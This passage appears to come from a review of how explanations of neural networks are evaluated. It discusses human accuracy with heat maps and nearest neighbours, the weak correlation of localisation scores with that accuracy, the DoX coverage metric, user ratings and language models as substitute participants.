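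These accuracies depend heavily on the choice of pictures. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly, and the rest were adversarial examples that it also got wrong. A participant who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except for the SOD group, which rejected more. When most labels are wrong, accepting more of them lowers accuracy even if the explanations are informative.

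For a more realistic estimate, Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. As a baseline, the network accepted its own labels whenever its confidence passed the best threshold, and it was right 80.8% of the time on ImageNet. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. Even people with heat maps from SOD, which has no access to the classifier, beat the network alone by about 6 points or more, so at least part of the benefit of heat maps didn't come from information about the network.

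On dog images, the network alone was right 81.1% of the time. People shown a heat map or only the confidence score did worse than that, while people shown nearest neighbours did best, at 82.9%. Nearest neighbours had lowered accuracy in the unweighted comparison, so a measure of an explanation's usefulness applies only to the mix of inputs used in the test.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also took part. Those shown nearest neighbours were right in 138 of 180 trials (77%), and those shown GradCAM were right in 102 of 150 (68%). The difference is less than two standard errors even if every answer is independent, so this is only weak evidence that experts benefit more from nearest neighbours than from GradCAM.

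### Correlating the scores with human accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three common scores for heat maps predict people's accuracy. All three compare the map with a human-drawn box around the object. The "pointing game" checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box. The second score is Network Dissection's ratio of intersection to union, computed for the box and the highlighted region. The third, a localisation score, counts the map as correct if this ratio exceeds 50% for the human-drawn box and a box around the highlighted region.

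For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For GradCAM on dogs, and for EP on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures.

Some of this weakness is due to noise. In the ImageNet experiment, 161 people answered 30 questions each, spread over 450 pictures and five conditions, so each combination of picture and condition received only about two answers. If the true chance of a correct answer averaged 0.75 and varied between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.2, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with two answers per picture, and a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.24. GradCAM's result on ImageNet is therefore compatible with a moderate relationship, but the near-zero correlations are harder to explain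 by noise.

The comparison also covered only pictures the network had classified correctly. The right answer was always to accept the label, so the correlations measure whether a well-placed heat map encourages acceptance. They don't show whether the scores predict how well people catch mistakes, which matters most for debugging.

These scores also don't measure faithfulness. In the fish example, a map that correctly highlights the fisherman's fingers would fail the pointing game, because the box is around the fish. Colin and colleagues examined faithfulness scores, which typically rely on removing the important pixels, and report that none appeared to predict when a heat map would be useful. With six methods and three tasks, they had at most 18 combinations to compare, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. Two other properties predicted failures better: how complex the explanation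 was, and how hard it was to tell what the highlighted features were.

### Counting the questions a text can answer

One automatic score, the Degree of Explainability (DoX), has done better in tests with people. Sovrano and Vitali (2023) propose this score for text in *An objective metric for Explainable AI*. They base it on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining means answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. A text therefore scores higher when it answers more of the relevant questions, such as why, how or what if, about each aspect of its subject. Their software extracts statements from the text and uses language models to find answers among them.

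In simplified form, with $A$ for the set of aspects and $r_a$ for the share of questions about aspect $a$ that the text answers, the score is

$$\text{DoX} \approx \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} r_a$$

Suppose a letter explains why a bank rejected a loan application. The letter is scored on three questions about the applicant's existing loan and three about her income. If it answers all three about the existing loan and one about her income, its score is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67.

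Sovrano and Vitali ran two user studies with more than 190 participants, using explanations from AI systems in healthcare and finance. Explanations with higher DoX also scored higher on an objective measure of usability. They conclude that DoX could be a cheaper and more consistent alternative to user studies, for example when checking whether a system meets legal requirements.

This is good evidence that the score measures something people can use, at least for these two systems. But DoX measures only how much an explanation covers. Sovrano and Vitali treat truth as a separate matter, so a false explanation can score as high as a true one. If the bank's network had rejected the applicant because of her postcode, the letter would still score 0.67. Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the network would take a separate test. To score a heat map or a direction in a hidden layer with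 DoX, someone would first have to describe it in writing.

### Satisfaction and understanding

User studies often ask people to rate explanations. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about a network's units in ordinary language. They tested it on a network that generates faces and on a small image classifier. For each network, nine people with different levels of expertise rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including clarity, correctness and usefulness. Two language models also rated them.

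| Rater | Face generator | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Intermediate | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Claude Opus | 4.60 | 4.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.25 | 4.27 |

Chouman and colleagues interpret the experts' lower ratings as appropriate scepticism. For the face generator, beginners rated correctness 4.29 on average and experts rated it 3.63. Beginners can do little to check whether an answer matches the network, so their rating mostly reflects how correct the answers sounded.

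The raters barely agreed on which answers were better. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07 for one network and 0.06 for the other. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to some raters being stricter than others, and point out that two raters were within one point of each other in more than 75% of cases. This is weak evidence of agreement, because raters who chose at random, giving a 3 in 25% of cases, a 4 in 45% and a 5 in 30%, would average 4.05 and be within one point of each other 85% of the time.

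Ratings are poor evidence of understanding, though they can show that an explanation is confusing or that its intended users dislike it. Hase and Bansal's students also rated the explanations, and the ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. The composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve results with either kind of data.

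### Language models as participants

A language model could take a person's place in a prediction test. It would receive the same examples, with or without explanations, and predict the network's answers to new inputs. This may save little money, since Colin and colleagues spent only about 50 dollars to test one method on one task. The savings would be larger for tasks that require experts or many hours of work.

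Paulo and Belrose's intruder task gives some reason for optimism, because Claude's scores for features closely followed people's, but recognising a feature is easier than predicting a decision. Chouman and colleagues' study is less encouraging, because both language models gave higher ratings than people overall and did not reliably rank the seven qualities as people did. For the image classifier, Claude rated trustworthiness second-highest, while people rated it sixth. Across the two networks and two models, the rank correlations with people's average ratings range from about 0.2 to 0.7, although Chouman and colleagues describe the order as consistent.

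A language model may also lack the weaknesses that make human studies informative. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants missed large mistakes, apparently because they were overloaded. A model that handles long explanations easily might catch those mistakes, which would give the explanation a high utility that it doesn't have for people. Conversely, a model may be able to do the task without the explanation. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, needed no descriptions of activations to outperform Qwen3-8B in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments.

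The 2026 result by Karvonen and others on edited prompts, which Bazzani and Mossing cite, comes closer to a simulatability test for hidden layers. Several methods that read activations did no better than the transcript alone, so their explanation utility by that comparison was about zero. An audit could measure debugging utility the same way by giving some auditors descriptions of the activations and others only the model's inputs and outputs.

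To validate a language model as a substitute for people, researchers would need to compare how much each explanation improves the language model's accuracy with how much it improves people's. Similar accuracy with the explanation is not enough, because the explanation could raise people's accuracy from 60% to 75% while the language model scores 75% with or without it.
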